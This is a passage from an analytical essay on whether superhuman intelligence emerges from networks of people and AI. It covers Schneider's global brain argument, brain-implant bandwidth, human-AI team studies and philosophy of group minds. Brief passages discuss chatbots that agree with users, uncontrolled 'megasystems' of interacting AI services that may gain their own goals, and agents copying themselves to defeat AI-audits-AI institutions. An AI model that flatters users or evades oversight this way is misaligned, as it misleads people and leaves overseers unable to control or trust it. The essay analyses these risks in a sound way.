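AI agents, which take many steps towards a goal without waiting for instructions, need people less still. An agent can write a program, run it, read the error message and try again. This is the loop of action and perception that Heylighen asked for, although the agent acts through a computer instead of a body. An agent that runs an experiment can also learn something that no person has written down, so Heylighen's picture of a closed system does not fit these agents.

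His objection still has some force where feedback is slow or hard to interpret. A program passes or fails its tests within seconds, but a nurse may need days to find out whether a change in treatment helped, and has to be in the room to notice. METR found that models do much better when success is easy to check, which fits this pattern. An agent that relies on the internet, a laboratory and other companies' software is also hard to call a separate machine.

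### Schneider's Global Brain Argument

The American philosopher Susan Schneider also expects a superhuman network, but her argument does not depend on Heylighen's claims about bodies. *From LLMs to the Global Brain* (Schneider, 2024) sets out her argument in four premises. The last column gives her view as of January 2025, when she completed the paper.

| Premise | What it claims | Her view |
|---|---|---|
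| Hyperintelligence | AI becomes "hyperintelligent" | True |
| Global reach | At least one such AI becomes an integrated worldwide network | Uncertain, but likely within five to ten years |
| Nodes | People connect to it as two-way nodes | True |
| Membership | If the first three premises hold, connected people are part of a global brain | Accepted |

A hyperintelligent AI is either a superintelligence or what Schneider calls a "savant system". Savants have general abilities that are far beyond ours in some respects and deficient in others. A chatbot, for example, can write a ten-page paper in seconds, but it makes up facts and tends to agree with whoever is using it. Schneider thinks it is a mistake to wait for an AI that matches human abilities. To build one, engineers would have to make a savant worse at what it does best. A savant might also become superintelligent without ever being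 at a human level.

A pocket calculator also combines superhuman skill with obvious deficits, but Schneider does not count it as a savant because a savant has to work across many subjects. Current chatbots do, so her first premise is true of them. The premise is also fairly easy to satisfy, since a savant can be much worse than people at important tasks. Her argument could therefore be sound even if the network is not a superintelligence.

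The second premise requires the network to be a complex adaptive system, one whose parts adjust to one another and whose overall behaviour is hard to predict from those parts, as with economies and flocks of birds. Schneider imagines Alphabet's search, email, maps and documents becoming more intelligent and more closely connected until they form an "Alphabet Global Brain". Companies can profit from connecting their services, and governments can use connected systems for security or surveillance. The result might be "leashed", with an organisation in control, or autonomous, with its own goals. She can't tell whether such a system already exists, partly because governments may be running secret ones. She forecasts that one will exist between about 2030 and 2035 at the latest.

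The third premise depends on the difference between one-way and two-way connections. A camera pointed at a beach only sends information. A person on a social media platform sends information with every click, and the platform changes what it shows in response, which affects what the person does next. Schneider calls such people "d-nodes", short for dynamical nodes. A phone is enough to make someone a d-node, so her argument doesn't require brain implants, which she thinks may never spread beyond medical use.

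She considers this premise already true. But as she words it, the premise requires people to be nodes in a global brain, and she does not know whether one exists. She shows only that people are two-way nodes in services that might become part of one.

Schneider says little in defence of the fourth premise, although the conclusion depends on it. A supermarket changes its stock according to what customers buy, and customers change what they buy according to the stock. This is a feedback loop, but the customers are not part of the supermarket and don't help run it. Cybernetics uses "system" broadly enough to cover the shop and its customers together, and Schneider may need only this broad sense, since she does not claim that a global brain would have feelings or self-awareness. A system in this sense is much less than the union that Turchin and Vikoulov describe.

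Schneider also notes that parts lose freedom when they form a larger whole, as cells do in a body, while the whole processes information more efficiently. This loss of freedom is called "dissolvence". If the same happens to people, a more capable global brain could leave its members with fewer choices, the opposite of what Turchin and Joslyn hoped for.

### The megasystem control problem

A network of this kind could be dangerous even if every company made its own AI safe. Schneider and her colleague Kyle Kilian call this the megasystem control problem. A megasystem is a set of connected AI services, and some may form unplanned when competing companies' products interact. Each company tests its own product, but nobody has the authority to control the combination. Schneider says that studying one chatbot to understand a megasystem is like studying one bird to explain how a flock moves.

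Two simple programs can together produce a result that neither would produce alone. Suppose one bookseller's program always charges 27% more than a rival, and the rival's program always charges 0.2% less than the first. Each rule looks reasonable, but together they raise the price by almost 27% in every round, so after 50 rounds a $20 book costs about $2.8 million. Neither seller wanted this, and testing or inspecting either program on its own would not reveal the problem.

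Either bookseller could end the spiral by setting a maximum price, but in a megasystem it might be hard to tell who should act. Schneider calls this the network identification problem. Several networks may use the same app for different purposes, and some participants may be hidden, so even specialists might not know where a network begins and ends. A person could be a node in several global brains without knowing how many.

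Her experimental evidence is limited. She cites an OpenAI simulation of hide-and-seek in which two teams of AI agents stockpiled objects to gain an advantage over each other. The agents discovered strategies nobody had taught them, but they were still pursuing the goal the researchers had set. The experiment supports her claim that interacting systems can behave unexpectedly, but it is much weaker evidence that AI services would combine into a single system with its own goals.

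Most research isn't designed to find out whether superhuman intelligence would arise in one machine or in a network. *The Future of AI is Many, Not One* (2026) points out that developers, benchmarks and most alignment work concentrate on single models, and that leaderboards reward companies for producing the next model. Because tests mostly measure one model at a time, the record of recent progress could miss gains that appear only when many systems work together.

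### What do populations of AI agents show?

In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, Google researchers Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) expect the next leap in intelligence to come from billions of people interacting with a far larger number of AI agents, not from a single superintelligent mind. They argue that earlier leaps came from new forms of social organisation, such as language, writing and bureaucracy, rather than from better individual brains. For example, a Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts did not understand their effect on the whole economy, but the accounting system worked anyway.

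Evans and colleagues draw their main experimental evidence from inside single models. DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, which reason in writing before they answer, produce what looks like a debate among several points of view. Amplifying this conversation improved their accuracy on hard problems. Models' reasoning also became more conversational when researchers rewarded them only for correct answers. Evans and colleagues call this internal debate a "society of thought" and conclude that good reasoning is social.

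The result may well be right, but it doesn't favour the network over the single machine, because a model that can simulate a useful debate by itself has less need of other minds.

Having many agents is not enough to make a group intelligent. Suppose 101 agents each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 60% of the time, and the group adopts the majority's answer. If the agents make their mistakes independently, the majority is right about 98% of the time. If they are copies of one model and all make the same mistakes, the majority is right no more often than a single agent. Copies with different information or different jobs would probably do somewhat better. Copies of one model could equally be described as a network or as one machine running many times.

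Moltbook, a public example of an agent population, appeared on 28 January 2026. It is a discussion forum like Reddit, but for AI agents, and an agent belonging to Matt Schlicht supposedly wrote its code. Evans and colleagues describe it as an early glimpse of billions of interacting minds. However, *Autoreflection* (2026) cites research by Ning Li, which found that many of the site's AI manifestos, cult leaders and spam bots were the work of people trying to attract attention. Moltbook is therefore poor evidence of what agents do when left to themselves. It is a better example of the network identification problem, since readers could not tell which participants were machines.

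Evans and colleagues also propose a way to govern such populations. They compare the usual training method, in which people correct a model's answers, to a parent correcting a child, and doubt that it can work for billions of agents. They suggest using institutions instead. A courtroom works because judge, attorney and jury have defined roles, regardless of who fills them. Governments could likewise give AI systems the role of auditing other AI systems, for example by checking a company's hiring software for discrimination.

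This addresses the megasystem control problem more directly than testing one model at a time. But Evans and colleagues go too far when they suggest that an agent's identity matters less than its ability to fill a role. They also point out that agents can copy themselves, and a court would be worthless if one agent could be the judge, the attorney and all twelve jurors. The institutions would need a reliable way to tell whether two agents were independent.

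### Last's distributed singularity

Cadell Last, who wrote his doctoral thesis at the Global Brain Institute in Brussels, describes a "distributed singularity" in *Global Brain* (Last, 2020). In this scenario, a superintelligence organises itself from the network of connections between people and information technology. Last thinks it may bring more cooperation and abundance.

According to Last, this also requires political change. *Global Commons in the Global Brain* (Last, 2016) proposes networks that combine automation with human collaboration and operate as commons, resources that belong to everyone, outside the control of states and markets. In a passage in the P2P Foundation's *From Ephemeralization and Stigmergy to the Global Brain*, Last rejects letting a small elite develop advanced technology in secret and prevent others from developing it openly.

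Last's proposal requires both intelligence and ownership to be distributed. Intelligence may be spread over millions of devices that one company owns, as in Schneider's Alphabet example. The commercial pressures she describes lead towards that outcome, so Last's commons would probably need deliberate political support and would not emerge just from the network's growth.

In *Return to Eden?* (2013), Heylighen expected a global brain to solve practically all of humanity's problems within a few decades, though he warned of dangers on the way, such as failures that spread through a tightly connected world. One participant in *Dialogue 11.1* (2015), a published exchange about this kind of scenario, found it plausible but saw no strong argument that it was likely. Individual AI systems might become superintelligent and dominant before a global brain emerges. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel instead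 expects early human-level AI to join people and simpler programs in a global brain, which then becomes superintelligent as a whole.

The evidence so far does not settle which would come first. Companies build the most capable systems as individual models, which fits the objection, but they immediately connect these models to millions of users, which fits Goertzel's expectation.

### If most of the network is machines

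Heylighen defines the global brain as a network of all people and their computers and communication links, with no person, organisation or machine in control. A network in which machines did nearly all of the thinking could still meet his definition. Evans and colleagues expect that there will eventually be trillions of agents alongside eight billion people. With even one trillion agents, people would make up less than 1% of the participants.

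People's share of the network matters less than what they contribute to it. One way to measure their contribution is to ask what the network would lose if they left. In 2012, web search would have lost its source of new pages and links. Today, a company that relied on AI agents would still get much of its code. But it would lose most of its judgement about what was worth building, if OpenAI's researchers are right that people supplied most of the main ideas behind GPT-6 Astra. By this test, people and machines still depend on each other.

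It is unclear how long this will last. Evans and colleagues say that people will remain involved, in mixed teams they call "centaurs", but their claim is partly a recommendation about how to design institutions. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) says that highly capable AI that does not act on its own is possible in theory, but it expects fully autonomous agents to have the most impact, because human oversight takes time and money and there is constant pressure to reduce it.

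People could stay constantly connected to the network after losing their part in its thinking. A hospital patient, for example, sends readings to the monitors and receives treatment in return, so she is a two-way node in Schneider's sense, but she does not practise medicine. Heylighen expected the global brain to challenge people to develop their abilities, and Turchin and Vikoulov expected those who joined to become more than they had been. A network of machines that only looked after people would be closer to the separate superintelligence that Good and Chalmers described, even if it spanned the world.

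## How closely can people and machines be joined, and what do they gain?

For people to share in superhuman thinking, and not merely be connected to it, the link between person and machine has to carry enough information, and the two have to achieve something together that neither could achieve alone. Researchers have measured how much information such links carry, in bits per second, and what pairing achieves, in trials that compare people, AI systems and people working with AI.

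### From Vinge's figures to today's implants

In 1993, Vinge proposed links between people and machines that would have carried 100 bits a second for stroke patients and about a million through the optic nerve. A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. He warned that the optic link would require an enormous web of precisely placed electrodes and a detailed understanding of how vision works. He thought it would be vastly harder to add such a link while keeping all the brain's existing pathways.

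The fastest implants today read brain signals through electrodes in the part of the cortex that controls movement. When a paralysed person tries to speak or move a hand, neurons there still fire, and a computer translates the pattern into words or cursor movements.

*Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* (Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues, 2026) reports on a man with 256 electrodes in his speech cortex. He has ALS, a disease that kills the nerve cells controlling the muscles. Over nearly two years he used the electrodes at home for more than 3,800 hours with no researcher present, produced almost two million words at an average of 56 a minute, and kept a full-time job. He rated 53% of his sentences as completely correct, corrected another 13% himself, and rated 26% as mostly correct. The other 8% or so were wrong. His carers need about 20 minutes a day to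 connect the wires, which pass through his skin.

Elon Musk's company Neuralink makes a wireless brain implant. AiSeek's *Neuralink gains FDA approval for first pivotal brain‑computer implant trial* (2026) reports that the implant had 21 trial participants in January 2026 and more than 30 by November, when American regulators allowed the company to begin the type of trial that can lead to approval. The available speed figures come from Neuralink itself. Tesla Mag's *Neuralink* reports that several participants moved a cursor at 8 to 10 bits a second, which Neuralink considers normal for an able-bodied person with a mouse, and that one exceeded 10 in his first week. Others typed up to 40 words a minute by imagining finger movements. Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026) reports that the company is aiming for 140, the speed of conversation.

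Electrodes implanted in the brain often fail. In Neuralink's first patient, the threads that carry them pulled back from the brain, and only 10–15% of the electrodes kept working. *Popular Science* reported that 39% worked in the second patient. Neuralink says that after changes to the procedure, signals were better in 18 of the next 20 participants, and that the device has caused no serious harm.

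Other systems are slower or less accurate. The faster of two people who tested a typing implant reached 22 words a minute with 1.6% of words wrong, according to Scientific American's *Brain implant allows people who are paralyzed to type using their thoughts*. *From deep brain stimulation to brain–computer interfaces* reports that an earlier speech implant reached 78 words a minute but got a quarter of the words wrong. Brainfingers, a headband that requires no surgery, stayed below 0.5 bits per second in *Comparison of Point-and-Click Performance Between the Brainfingers BCI and the Mouse*.

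The table puts words and cursor movements on the same scale by using five letters per word and one bit per letter, as explained below.

| System | Reported speed | Bits per second |
|---|---|---|
| Neuralink cursor, best participants | – | 8 to more than 10 |
| Earlier speech implant, 25% word errors | 78 words a minute | 6.5 |
| Speech implant in Card and colleagues' trial | 56 words a minute | 4.7 |
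| Neuralink finger typing, best result | 40 words a minute | 3.3 |
| Cursor in Card and colleagues' trial | – | 2.9 |
| Typing implant, faster of two users | 22 words a minute | 1.8 |
| Brainfingers headband | – | below 0.5 |

The comparison is rough because the choice of task clearly affects the result. In the Brainfingers study, an ordinary mouse carried about 5 to 6 bits a second, well below Neuralink's figure for a mouse. Even so, the best systems carry only about a tenth of what Vinge hoped for. They are more useful than this rate suggests, since a man can hold a job at less than 5 bits a second.

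The company Paradromics reports a much higher rate for its implant, more than 200 bits a second. It tested the implant in sheep by playing them sounds and identifying the sounds from their brain activity. Because the sheep weren't trying to communicate, the figure measures only what the electrodes can detect.

Vinge had stroke patients in mind, but many of them have lost brain tissue that a faster link would not replace. *From a surgeon's stroke to a third hemisphere* (Serruya, 2026) describes an orthopaedic surgeon whose stroke destroyed much of the left side of his brain, including areas he needed for speech. Speech implants work only if those areas are intact.

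### Why writing to the brain is harder

The speech implants send no signals back to the brain. Cochlear implants are the most successful devices that send signals into the nervous system. They stimulate the auditory nerve through about twenty electrodes and let many deaf people understand speech.

Vision has been much harder. Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, reported that after decades of work on retinal implants every recipient was still legally blind, and that the main companies had gone out of business. More recently, Holz and colleagues (2025), in *Subretinal Photovoltaic Implant to Restore Vision in Geographic Atrophy Due to AMD*, tested a chip in people who had lost their central vision. After a year, 26 of the 32 people they could assess read clearly more letters on an eye chart. The chip has 378 light-sensitive pixels, while a healthy optic nerve has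 about a million fibres. Neuralink also plans a device that would write images directly to the visual cortex. So far it has described an implant in a blind cat, and it still lists the human trial as upcoming in *Clinical Trials*.

All of these devices restore or partly replace a lost sense. Nobody has given a healthy person an additional high-speed channel, which Vinge considered the hardest case and Kurzweil's nanobots would have to provide.

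### Do people think at 10 bits a second?

Zheng and Meister doubt that such a channel would help much, because they estimate that human thought and action run at about 10 bits a second, too slow to make use of it.

To calculate the rate for a task, they count how many different things a person could have done in a given time, ignore differences that do not matter to the task, and take the logarithm to base 2. A good typist manages 120 words a minute. A keyboard has dozens of keys, but English is so predictable that each letter adds only about one bit on average:

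2 words/s × 5 letters/word × 1 bit/letter = 10 bits/s

How hard the typist strikes a key does not count, because it does not change the text. Typists slow down sharply when copying random letters, so they evidently rely on the predictability of ordinary text.

To rule out the fingers as the bottleneck, Zheng and Meister looked at contests that separate taking information in from acting on it. In blindfolded speedcubing, a competitor studies a Rubik's cube and then solves it without looking. The cube has about 2⁶⁵ arrangements, so identifying one takes 65 bits. A record holder inspected the cube in about 5.5 seconds, a rate of 12 bits a second. A shuffled pack of cards has about 2²²⁶ possible orders, and a memory champion learned one in 12.74 seconds, a rate of 18 bits a second.

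The figure of 10 bits a second is only an order-of-magnitude estimate, and "a few tens at most" would describe the data equally well. Zheng and Meister's list runs from about 5 bits a second for memorising binary digits to 28 to 45 for reading and 30 to 50 for recognising objects. Speech is about 13 if one counts letters as for the typist, but 39 in a study of 17 languages that assumed listeners could predict less from context.

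Both figures are tiny compared with what the senses collect. Each eye has about six million cones, the cells we use to see colour, and each cone can transmit about 270 bits a second. Together they can transmit 1.6 billion bits a second, roughly a hundred million times the rate of behaviour. Cells in the retina compress the signal before it leaves the eye, so the optic nerve carries at most about 100 million bits a second. Vinge's megabit would have used about 1% of that.

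The neuroscientists Britton Sauerbrei and Andrew Pruszynski dispute the estimate. According to *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model* (2026), they accept that the limit seems to hold for deliberate thought but not for unconscious control of movement, which they say occupies most neurons in the nervous system. A tennis player who decides to return a serve down the line makes a choice that contains a bit or two of information, while her nervous system adjusts dozens of muscles many times a second. Zheng and Meister do not count those adjustments because they all serve one choice. The two sides disagree mainly about what to count, and for conversation or planning the lower figure seems right.

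Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds*, notes that all the measurements come from people acting through their bodies, so they leave open whether a faster stream of plans or meanings exists inside. He thinks experiments should settle this, but he sees reasons to expect that any such stream is not enormously faster, since the brain evolved to control a body that moves at a certain speed. In *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*, even Matt Angle, who runs Paradromics and has a commercial interest in fast interfaces, puts human performance below 50 bits a second across many tasks.

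How much a message matters also has little to do with how many bits it contains. The answer to a marriage proposal contains at most one bit, but it can mean a great deal because the two people already know each other well. A machine with detailed information about its user could likewise do a lot with a short instruction, without a faster link.

### What a faster link would change

A text of a million bits is, by the typist's measure, about 200,000 English words, or two long novels. Absorbing it at 10 bits a second takes 100,000 seconds, or about 28 hours. At 40 bits a second, near the top of the range for reading, it takes about 7 hours. A one-megabit-per-second link would deliver it in one second.

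But the text can already reach the person's phone almost at once, since a typical American home downloads 262 million bits a second, according to The New York Times (2024). If understanding the text still takes 28 hours, moving it from the phone to an implant saves no time.

Advocates of merging can reply that the text need not pass through conscious reading. In Kurzweil's scheme, the artificial neocortex would do part of the thinking itself. Regions of the brain already exchange far more than 10 bits a second without our noticing, and by Zheng and Meister's figures, a single cortical neuron transmits about 10 bits a second. Their limit applies to a person's behaviour, so it does not by itself set a maximum for a link between the brain and an artificial part of it.

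The reply avoids one bottleneck but meets another, because somebody would have to work out how to translate signals between the brain and the machine. Serruya argues that connecting a slow brain to a fast computer does not speed up the brain, just as adding USB ports to a computer does not speed up its processor. Most neurons fire no more than about 200 times a second, however many electrodes record them. He wants to test whether an outside module could supply some of the computing that a damaged brain has lost. His volunteers would be people with epilepsy who already have electrodes implanted ahead of surgery. If simply connecting two brain regions through the module helped, the patient would have needed a better connection. If performance improved only when the module did some processing of its own, the module would be working a little like an extra piece of brain. The experiment is still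 only a proposal, but it could test the idea of an exocortex.

A decoder with better access to the brain would also pick up words that a person is reading silently, considering or deliberately holding back. Someone answering an irritating email may think of a rude reply before choosing a polite one, and would want only the polite one sent. Jiang concludes that the user has to select and confirm what counts as a message, which happens at the user's own pace. He is also sceptical about uploading physical skills, because a pattern of activity from one pianist's brain would have to fit another person's hands, muscles and habits of correcting mistakes.

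### Brain-to-brain experiments

Engineers have joined brains to each other as well as to machines. In 2014 Carles Grau and colleagues sent the greetings "hola" and "ciao" in binary code from a person in India to people in France, at a few bits a minute. The best-known later experiment, *BrainNet* (2019), by a group at the University of Washington, linked three people at a time.

The three played a game like Tetris, in which a falling block has to fit into a gap. Two of them, the senders, could see the whole screen and had to decide whether to rotate the block. Each answered by looking at one of two lights that flickered at different rates, and electrodes on the scalp detected which one. The third person, the receiver, could not see the gap. A magnetic coil at the back of the receiver's head produced a flash of light in their vision for "rotate" and no flash for "don't". The receiver then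 also answered through scalp electrodes. The senders saw the result and had a chance to correct it. Five groups played 16 rounds each and got 81% right on average.

The link transmitted one yes-or-no answer from each sender at a time, without a picture of the block or the sender's reasons. Each sender could have conveyed the same information faster by pressing a button to light a lamp in the receiver's room. In a further test, the researchers corrupted one sender's answers, and receivers learned to rely on the other sender. This was the most interesting result, because a group must learn whom to rely on to benefit from members of different reliability, though people can do this by talking.

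### What became of human–computer chess

Even if a direct link adds little so far, people may still gain by working with AI through a screen. An early example is a chess match between Garry Kasparov and Veselin Topalov in which both used computers, played five years after Vinge suggested that tournaments admit teams of people and computers. It ended 3–3, although Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 without computers a month before. Kasparov (2010), in *The Chess Master and the Computer*, explained that the computers had cancelled his advantage in calculating tactics.

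In 2005, two American amateurs with three ordinary computers won an online chess tournament open to any combination of people and machines, finishing ahead of grandmasters who also had computers. Kasparov credited the amateurs' method. They knew how to query their programs and when to look deeper, which he thought mattered more than being strong players or having a powerful machine.

The advantage disappeared as engines improved. Eventually even the world champion could rarely find a better move than an engine, and a player who overruled one was usually making a mistake. Correspondence chess, in which players have days for each move, still allows engines. Nearly every game in its recent world championship finals has been a draw, so anything the players add seldom decides the result.

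### When does a pair beat its better member?

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better, by 0.23 standard deviations.

The losses came from decision tasks, where pairs fell 0.27 standard deviations short. In tasks that involved creating something, such as a text or an image, pairs came out 0.19 standard deviations ahead, but only about a tenth of the 370 comparisons were of this kind, and the gain could have been chance. The results also depended on whether the person or the AI was better alone. In one experiment, people classified birds correctly 81% of the time and the AI 73%, and together they reached 90%. In another, the AI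 spotted fake hotel reviews 73% of the time and people 55%, and together they reached 69%, so the people would have done better to accept every answer the AI gave.

A calculation shows why. Suppose a doctor diagnoses 80% of cases correctly and an AI 90%, and their mistakes are unrelated. Both are right in 72% of cases and both wrong in 2%. In the remaining 26% only one is right, the AI in 18% and the doctor in 8%. A doctor who always knew which to believe would be right in 98% of all cases, while one who decided by tossing a coin would be right in 85%, which is worse than the AI alone. To beat the AI, the doctor has to pick the right answer in more than 18 out of 26 such disagreements, or about 69%.

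Synergy therefore requires the person and the AI to make different mistakes, and the person to recognise which of them is wrong when they disagree. If the doctor were wrong whenever the AI was, there would be nothing to gain from consulting both. The second condition gets harder to meet as AI improves, as it did for chess players years ago. With an AI that is right 98% of the time, the doctor would have to choose correctly in more than 92% of disagreements to do better than the AI alone.

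The systems in those experiments are old, but newer trials show similar problems. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 British adults descriptions of medical problems and asked what was wrong and what to do. Language models given the same descriptions named a relevant condition about 95% of the time. People who consulted those models did so less than 35% of the time, no better than people who used a search engine or any other method they chose. The people using the models left out symptoms or failed to pick the right suggestion from several. The models dated from 2024, and later ones may be better at asking for missing details. Still, the knowledge was available and most of it never reached people's answers, even though a screen can easily display it fast enough.

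People can also misjudge whether AI is helping them. In a 2025 METR trial, 16 experienced programmers took 19% longer to finish their work when they could use AI, but believed it had made them 20% faster. METR's follow-up in early 2026 suggested that newer tools did save time, but METR could not determine how much, partly because many programmers no longer wanted to do tasks without AI.

Two larger trials had better results, but neither tested the AI alone, so they can show that AI helped people but not that people and AI together did better than AI alone. Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2025), in *The Cybernetic Teammate*, studied 776 professionals at Procter & Gamble developing product ideas. One person with AI did about as well as two people without it, and pairs with AI were the most likely to produce ideas in the top tenth.

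The other was the Swedish MASAI trial of breast screening, with about 106,000 women. Normally two radiologists read each scan. In the trial, software scored the risk first, then one radiologist read the low-risk scans and two read the high-risk ones. This method found 29% more cancers than standard screening, with 44% less reading. The final results in January 2026 also showed slightly fewer cancers found between screenings, 1.55 per thousand women compared with 1.76. The trial's designers had mostly settled in advance how much the radiologists would rely on the software, so the radiologists did not have to decide this case by case. This may be a more dependable way to get people and machines to work well together than asking each user to judge the machine correctly.

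### When everyone asks the same machine

A tool can help each person who uses it and still make the group less inventive. Doshi and Hauser (2024), in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content*, asked about 300 people to write very short stories and offered some of them ideas from GPT-4. Readers rated stories about 8% more novel when the writers could ask for five ideas than when they had no help. But the stories written with AI were more alike than those written without it.

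*ChatGPT decreases idea diversity in brainstorming* (Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch, 2025) reports an extreme case in which people had to invent a toy using a brick and a fan. Among those who used ChatGPT, 94% of the ideas overlapped with someone else's, and nine people independently called their toy "Build-a-Breeze Castle". The people who worked without ChatGPT all had different ideas.

This loss of variety is a problem for anyone who expects connected people to become cleverer as a group, because a group finds more solutions than its members would alone when they look in different places. Individuals have little reason to notice the loss. In Doshi and Hauser's experiment, each writer got a better story, and only someone who read all the stories could see that they had become more alike.

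Using a variety of models may not restore the variety of ideas. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) compared the answers that many language models from different companies gave to open-ended requests. When the researchers asked 25 of them for a metaphor about time, most answers were versions of "time is a river" or "time is a weaver."

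## Could people and machines become one conscious mind?

Vikoulov expects people and AI systems to become one self-aware mind. People and AI systems that merely do better together than apart are still separate. Becoming one mind would require that a machine can be part of a person's mind, that a group can have a mind of its own, and that the group's mind is conscious. Philosophers have argued for each of these claims separately, and someone can accept one and reject the others.

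### Can a notebook be part of a mind?

In *The extended mind*, Clark and Chalmers (1998) discuss Tetris, a computer game in which players fit falling shapes into gaps. Imagining a shape turned through 90 degrees takes about a second, while choosing and pressing a button to turn it on the screen takes about 0.3 seconds. Players often press the button to find out whether a shape will fit, which replaces some of the thinking they would otherwise do in their heads. If a brain implant did the same job, we would call it part of the player's thinking. Clark and Chalmers see no good reason to treat the button differently because it is outside the skull.

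Clark and Chalmers then apply this reasoning to beliefs. Inga wants to visit the Museum of Modern Art, remembers that it is on 53rd Street, and goes there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes everything he learns in a notebook. He looks up the museum, finds the same address, and goes there. We say that Inga believed the museum was on 53rd Street before she recalled it. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto likewise believed it before he opened the notebook, because his notebook serves the same function as her memory.

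Otto's case is convincing because he rarely acts without consulting the notebook, can always get at it easily, trusts its contents automatically, and accepted each entry when he wrote it down. Clark and Chalmers are unsure whether the last condition is necessary. They think the speed of the link matters little, since someone with slow access to her own memory still has beliefs. A machine could therefore become part of a mind without a brain implant.

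For many people, a phone now meets the conditions of constant use and easy access. An AI system's answer to a new question meets fewer of the conditions, because the user has never accepted it before and may want to check it. By these criteria, a machine is most clearly part of someone's mind when the person accepts its output without checking it.

The main objection is that the notebook does not work like memory. Popple (2026) argues in *The Write Kind of Memory* that biological memory reconstructs and regulates what it holds, while a notebook only stores it. If Inga hears that the museum has moved, she may also start to doubt what she remembers about the café next door. Otto's notebook changes only when he edits it. Software that updates related entries could narrow this gap. A more basic objection is that something can be closely connected to a process without being part of it. A diver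 depends on her air tank for every breath, but it is not part of her lungs. Clark and Chalmers can answer that the tank does not do what lungs do, so the dispute returns to how closely the notebook matches memory.

The philosopher Brie Gertler considers the claim about beliefs more contentious than the claim about thinking. Clark and Chalmers listed their names in order of how strongly each believed the thesis.

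Even if Clark and Chalmers are right, their argument supports only part of Vikoulov's claim. They accept that experiences may depend entirely on what happens inside the head. They also allow that one person's beliefs could be partly in another person's memory, as in a couple who rely on each other. But if Ann relies on Ben for names and Ben relies on Ann for dates, they still have two minds, though the minds overlap.

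### What makes a group an agent?

List (2015), in *What is it like to be a group agent?*, defines an agent as a system that represents the world both as it is and as the system would like it to be, and that can act on both representations. A company or a court can meet this definition, but the shoppers who happen to be in a supermarket do not, nor do two people carrying a piano downstairs together, because their separate intentions explain what they do. Economists successfully explain the behaviour of firms by treating them as agents, so List thinks we should provisionally accept that group agents exist.

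A group's view can differ from the view of most of its members. Suppose three judges have to decide whether a woman owes damages. She owes them only if she made a contract and broke it.

| | Did she make a contract? | Did she break it? | Does she owe damages? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Judge B | Yes | No | No |
| Judge C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

If the court votes on the two questions of fact and bases its decision on the results, it orders her to pay, even though two of the three judges think she owes nothing. The decision belongs to the court as a whole, but it comes entirely from the judges' votes and the rule for combining them.

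A network therefore needs a way to settle disagreements before it can act as one agent, and the two-way links Schneider describes do not provide one. De Mul, in *Encyclopedias, hive minds and global brains*, describes "edit wars" on Wikipedia, in which rival groups keep rewriting the same entry. During such a war, it is hard to say what Wikipedia as a whole believes about the subject.

List thinks that groups can literally be aware of things. In his examples, the FBI can be aware of a piece of evidence, and his university is more or less asleep during the vacation, when only an emergency will wake it. Awareness in this sense means having information and using it, which leaves open whether a group feels anything.

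### Block's nation that simulates a mind

Functionalists define a mental state by what causes it and what it does, regardless of what it is made of. If they are right, a group with the right organisation could have every mental state that a person has. The philosopher Ned Block tried to show in *Troubles with Functionalism* that this is absurd.

Block imagines a complete table of how your mind works. The table lists the response and the next state for every state your mind can be in and every signal it can receive. He then gives each of the billion people in China a two-way radio and responsibility for one entry in the table. Satellites display a letter for the current state. For example, when the letter is G and a particular signal arrives, the person responsible for that entry presses a button that moves an artificial body, and changes the letter to M. For an hour, the body behaves exactly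 as you would.

If someone pinches the artificial body, it winces, but Block doubts that anything feels pain. He does not think the system's slowness matters, because we might meet intelligent beings whose conversations we could follow only by speeding up a film of them. In *The China Brain*, an extract from the same work, Block (1978) admits that a lump of grey matter also seems unlikely to have feelings. But we know that brains can have them, because we have both. We have no such knowledge about the nation, and the best explanation of its winces is that people designed them to imitate ours.

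Functionalists therefore have to show that the nation feels something, although this does not prove that it feels nothing. Anyone who expects a network to be conscious has to show the same of the network.

### Is the United States conscious?

In *If Materialism Is True, the United States Is Probably Conscious*, Schwitzgebel (2014) is more willing to accept a strange conclusion. By materialism he means the view that we are conscious because of how our matter is organised. He asks readers to imagine visitors from another planet who look like woolly mammoths, make friends, enjoy Shakespeare and have ten million insects in their heads instead of neurons. None of the insects understands Shakespeare, but together they do what a brain does. Schwitzgebel thinks a materialist should accept that the visitors are conscious, because denying it would show a prejudice in favour of bodies like ours.

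Most materialists also accept that rabbits are conscious, so consciousness does not require great intelligence. Schwitzgebel argues that the United States resembles a rather unintelligent version of his mammoths. It takes in food, defends itself when attacked, monitors itself through the census, and moves a great deal of information between its parts. A human brain has about 10¹¹ neurons with about a thousand connections each, or 10¹⁴ connections. The United States has about 3 × 10⁸ people, each with about 10⁸ light-sensitive cells in an eye. If one 300th of what those cells receive counts as communication from other people, the country also has about 10¹⁴ connections.

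The comparison shows that the country has plenty of information, but Schwitzgebel agrees that quantity is not enough, since a huge download would not be conscious. Consciousness depends on how the parts work together, and in this respect the United States is less like the mammoths. Chalmers suggested to him that the country's abilities come mostly from individual Americans and only slightly from the relations between them. A mammoth steered by two intelligent pilots who talk to each other would probably not have a mind of its own. A few hundred million people who communicate by speech and writing seem closer to the two pilots than to the ten million insects.

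Other philosophers have looked for a rule that excludes such groups from being conscious. Kammerer (2015), in *How a Materialist Can Deny That the United States is Probably Conscious*, proposed one that a materialist could accept. Schwitzgebel, in *Is the United States Phenomenally Conscious?*, replied that the rule seems ad hoc, might not exclude existing groups, and would make a group's consciousness depend on seemingly irrelevant details inside its members.

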